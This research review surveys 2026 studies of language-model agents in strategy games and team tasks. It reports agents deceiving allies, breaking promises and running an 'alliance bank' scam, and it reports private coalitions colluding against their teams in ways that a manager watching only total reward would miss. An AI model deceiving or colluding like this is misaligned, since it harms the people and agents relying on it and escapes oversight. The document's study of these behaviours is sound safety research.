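O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a simplified version of the board game Risk to study alliances that nobody enforces. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players always want the same regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so they often cannot tell who is ahead.

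Each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack its neighbours. It can also start one private conversation of up to eight messages and place up to two support troops on other players' territories. It cannot keep the support troops, so giving them away does not reduce its own forces, but they strengthen a rival. Players may promise anything in a conversation, and the game has no penalty for breaking a promise.

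Forty people played 82 games in total, with three language models as opponents in each game. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with language models in all four seats. They used a mixed pool of six models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast) and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro separately as a strong player.

| | People | Mixed pool of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
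|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of support given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of support received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

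People ended about a quarter of their negotiations without an agreement, while the models nearly always agreed to something. People received almost six times as many promises of support as they gave, whereas the models gave more than they received. The models' readiness to help therefore seems to have benefited their human opponents.

Both people and models broke many of their agreements. The mixed pool kept slightly more of them than people did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly more reliable than people.

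GPT-5.2 measured deception by reading the conversations and the private reasoning the models wrote before sending their messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived others more often than the mixed pool did, even though it kept more of its agreements. This is possible because a player can keep every promise and still hide that it wants its ally's territory.

In one game, the Yellow player hid such a conflict from Blue. It allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance to gain Blue's support. Yellow finally betrayed Blue and won on turn 17.

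### Which instructions helped agents win?

O'Neill and colleagues next changed an agent's instructions to see whether this would help it win against unmodified agents. They tested each change on 162 starting positions.

| Change to the agent | Games won out of 162 | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 (22.2%) | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation allowed | 20 (12.3%) | – | – |
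| Negotiate with only one partner | 27 (16.7%) | 77.0% | 7.4% |
| Make more ambitious demands | 50 (30.9%) | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask for more support | 50 (30.9%) | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 53 (32.7%) | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Agents that could not negotiate won far fewer games, so alliances were valuable even without enforcement. Agents that kept to one partner became more reliable and much more honest. They also won fewer games than the unmodified agents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

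Instructing agents to deceive helped them win 17 more games. It made them say much more that was deceptive, but reduced the rate of kept agreements by only about eight percentage points. Their negotiations still ended in a deal 93.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the instruction, so the other players evidently did not become more reluctant to deal with them.

Deception was not necessary for this improvement. Agents that asked for more support won almost as many games, and their honesty and reliability hardly changed. They received nearly twice as many promises of support per deal as the unmodified agents, so the other models were apparently willing to give more help than agents usually requested.

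All these gains came at the opponents' expense, because each game has only one winner. The opponents could not learn from earlier games, so the results do not show how long either strategy would work against players who remembered it.

### Private coalitions inside a team

A subgroup can also form a coalition against its own team. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether some members of a team of language models would pursue their own interests at the expense of the rest, and whether their messages would reveal it. The models were supposed to work together to divide software tasks, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings.

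Their measure starts with regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If $r_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s share of the team's reward when the agents choose $x$, its regret is:

$$\delta_i(x)=\max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x)$$

The advantage of a coalition $S$ is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members:

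$$\text{Advantage}(S)=\frac{1}{|A\setminus S|}\sum_{i\notin S}\delta_i(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i(x)$$

Here $A$ is the whole team. If two members of a team of six each end up 1 point below the best they could have done, and the other four each end up 4 points below, the pair's advantage is 3 points. This could happen by luck, so Nakamura and colleagues compared each result with the same tasks done without a private channel. They also had GPT-5.4 rate the evidence of collusion in the agents' messages from 0 to 5.

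The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but no instruction or hint to collude. Across 19 models, the collusion rating rose by a statistically significant average of 0.51 points. The coalition's advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no real effect. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but it would rise in about half of them by chance.

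Even the change in the messages is hard to interpret. In one private message, an agent claimed a task that suited it, recommended another to its partner and suggested they avoid duplicating work. This could be ordinary teamwork. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of this from that of secrecy.

In a follow-up with 50 paired runs, GPT-4.1 Mini gained a significant advantage from the private channel. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result is only preliminary evidence that some models collude in their actions without being asked.

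When the researchers told the pair to maximize their combined reward, collusion became much more common. The coalition's advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion rating rose by at least one point in the same number. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that did not help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the software task, a pair of Kimi K2 agents gained little even when they could choose first, because they overlooked better options.

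In a test with Kimi K2, telling the colluding pair to maximize their joint reward gave them a greater advantage than telling them to deceive and manipulate the others. When colluders claimed authority or offered favours in return for help, both sometimes went for the same attractive task, which in the worst cases left the coalition with more than two and a half times as much regret.

A coalition's success also depended on its members' power within the team. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the supply of shared resources. Instructed coalitions that included this agent usually gained an advantage, often without reducing the team's total reward. In those cases, a manager who looked only at the total would miss the coalition. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to help themselves and were less successful.

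When several agents falsely claimed that the same colleague was unavailable all week, the others' belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. When each liar named a different colleague, the others often rejected the claims if the network let them check with nearby colleagues, but these lies disrupted the meeting schedule more than lies about a single colleague. Monitoring the private channel significantly reduced collusion, as did verifying claims.

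### Do the weaker players unite against the strongest?

So far, there is little evidence that language models unite against the leading player, as people often do in Diplomacy, even when the models coordinate their votes well.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models in two six-player elimination games, Survivor and Dead Last. The strongest model was GPT-5-mini, and several others were much smaller. The players talk and then vote to remove someone. In Survivor, a jury chooses the winner. In Dead Last, removing a player takes a strict majority, and the last three players share 100 points only if they all propose the same split.

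The models played 90 games of Survivor and 150 of Dead Last. After naming an ally, they spared that player in the next vote 79% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. A random vote would spare the ally 73% of the time, so these rates show less loyalty than they seem to. They also cover only the next vote, and a model could still vote against its ally later.

Calls for a joint vote are better evidence of coordination. Models that called on others to remove a player voted for that player 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After such a call, 65% of the other players' votes also went to the target. Stronger models switched to another player's proposal when their own lost support. Weak models often broke their own calls by voting for a player nobody had mentioned, which looks more like confusion than betrayal.

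The other players usually voted with GPT-5-mini instead of using this ability to hold it back. After its first call to remove someone, 74% of their votes went to its target, and the group eliminated that player 69% of the time. This helped the strongest player remove its rivals, though He and colleagues did not test whether the others knew how strong it was.

So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, gives players even more reason to betray their allies. Four players place chips on shared piles and try to capture them. Each player needs help from others to survive, but only one can win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports 146 games between language models in January 2026 and 605 games in which a person faced three of them.

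Gemini 3 Flash won most of the longest games between models. Its most common trick was to offer to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", promise to return them later, and then declare the bank closed. In 16 games against copies of itself, it never mentioned the bank, and the players talked about taking turns instead. Each copy won about a quarter of these games, but this is not evidence of fairness, because identical players would win equally often even if they constantly betrayed one another.

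People won 88.4% of their games against the models. When a model captured a pile, the victim was another model 86% of the time. Random choices would have hit other models at most two thirds of the time while the person was still playing, so the models attacked each other more often than chance would predict. The human appeared in 92% of the models' private notes, but the models did not form a joint defence.

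Only about a tenth of the sessions reached the end, but people quitting after a loss does not explain the result. The human had been eliminated in only 20 of 2,900 games that people abandoned after playing at least one turn. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, which took part in most of the games. More capable models might coordinate better.

Duffy and colleagues described Diplomacy in text clearly enough that a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters could complete matches without special training, though larger models played best. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) then trained a larger model, Qwen3-235B, on the game and examined how its behaviour changed.

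The data came from 6,400 games in two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play. The model was rewarded mainly for gaining supply centres, with a small bonus for sending messages. It received no direct reward for keeping promises, forming alliances or winning.

Yan and colleagues showed other language models short pieces of text from early and late in the successful run, and tested whether a description of a suspected change helped them tell which piece came first. Descriptions of two habits clearly helped: asking questions to gather intelligence, and dividing the map into "your area" and "my area".

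The results were not significant for two behaviours that matter more for alliances: appealing to a common threat, and proposing a pact while secretly planning to attack the same power. The study therefore provides no good evidence that training made the model more likely to unite others against an enemy or to betray its partners. Each piece of text was only 250 tokens long (roughly 190 words), so the test could easily have missed a plan that developed over several turns.

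### Habits, instructions and skill

These experiments measure several things at once. A language model that keeps a promise may be following a habit from its general training, obeying its instructions or choosing a good strategy. One that breaks a promise may have planned to betray its ally or just lost track of the game.

Instructions clearly matter. Tewolde and colleagues' models, told to maximize their own points, mostly defected when given no help. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which each model represents a nation and is told in the prompt that points are the only measure of its performance and that the other side may not keep its word. Given such instructions, a model that breaks a promise to gain points is partly doing as it was told.

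Other evidence suggests that cooperative habits are easy to override. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. According to *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), giving agents an identity in the prompt can make them cooperate less. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their game alone led models to deceive in ways they would have refused if asked directly.

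Advice in the prompt can also make up for missing skill. When Yan and colleagues added advice based on their findings to the prompt of an untrained model, its score in Diplomacy rose by 14.2%. Agents in the conquest game similarly won more often when they asked for support, as they already knew how to make such deals but had not asked for enough.

Models do not accept every offer, however. *Age of LLM* (2026) tested them in a two-player war game, where a win is worth three points and peace gives each side one. They accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. The one peace agreement involved GLM 5.2, which was losing and so had reason to prefer a guaranteed point. The models that nearly always made deals in the conquest game had other enemies to fight and lost little by agreeing, so they probably did not agree just out of politeness.

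### Does keeping promises leave an agent open to exploitation?

Instructing agents to deceive in O'Neill and colleagues' game showed that an honest agent can lose out to a dishonest one. But Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mixed pool and won about twice as many games. It was also a stronger player and deceived others more often, so its success does not prove that keeping promises helped.

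The models were probably easiest to exploit when they agreed to give too much. An agent that promises support and asks for none in return can lose even if everyone keeps their word. Asking for equal help would protect it against a partner that bargains hard, but not against one that lies about its plans.

Some models are more easily deceived than others. In two experiments in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), deception by GPT-5.4 affected Gemma 4-31B much more than it affected Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 also had more effect on Gemma. A team of different models may therefore have members that an adversary can mislead much more easily than the rest.

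Conversation can spread cooperation as well as lies. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (*You Only Align Once*, 2026) found that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between teams, one agent trained to cooperate could lead untrained agents to cooperate just by talking to them. A trustworthy member could therefore help hold a coalition together, but agents so easily persuaded may also listen to an adversary that only pretends to cooperate.
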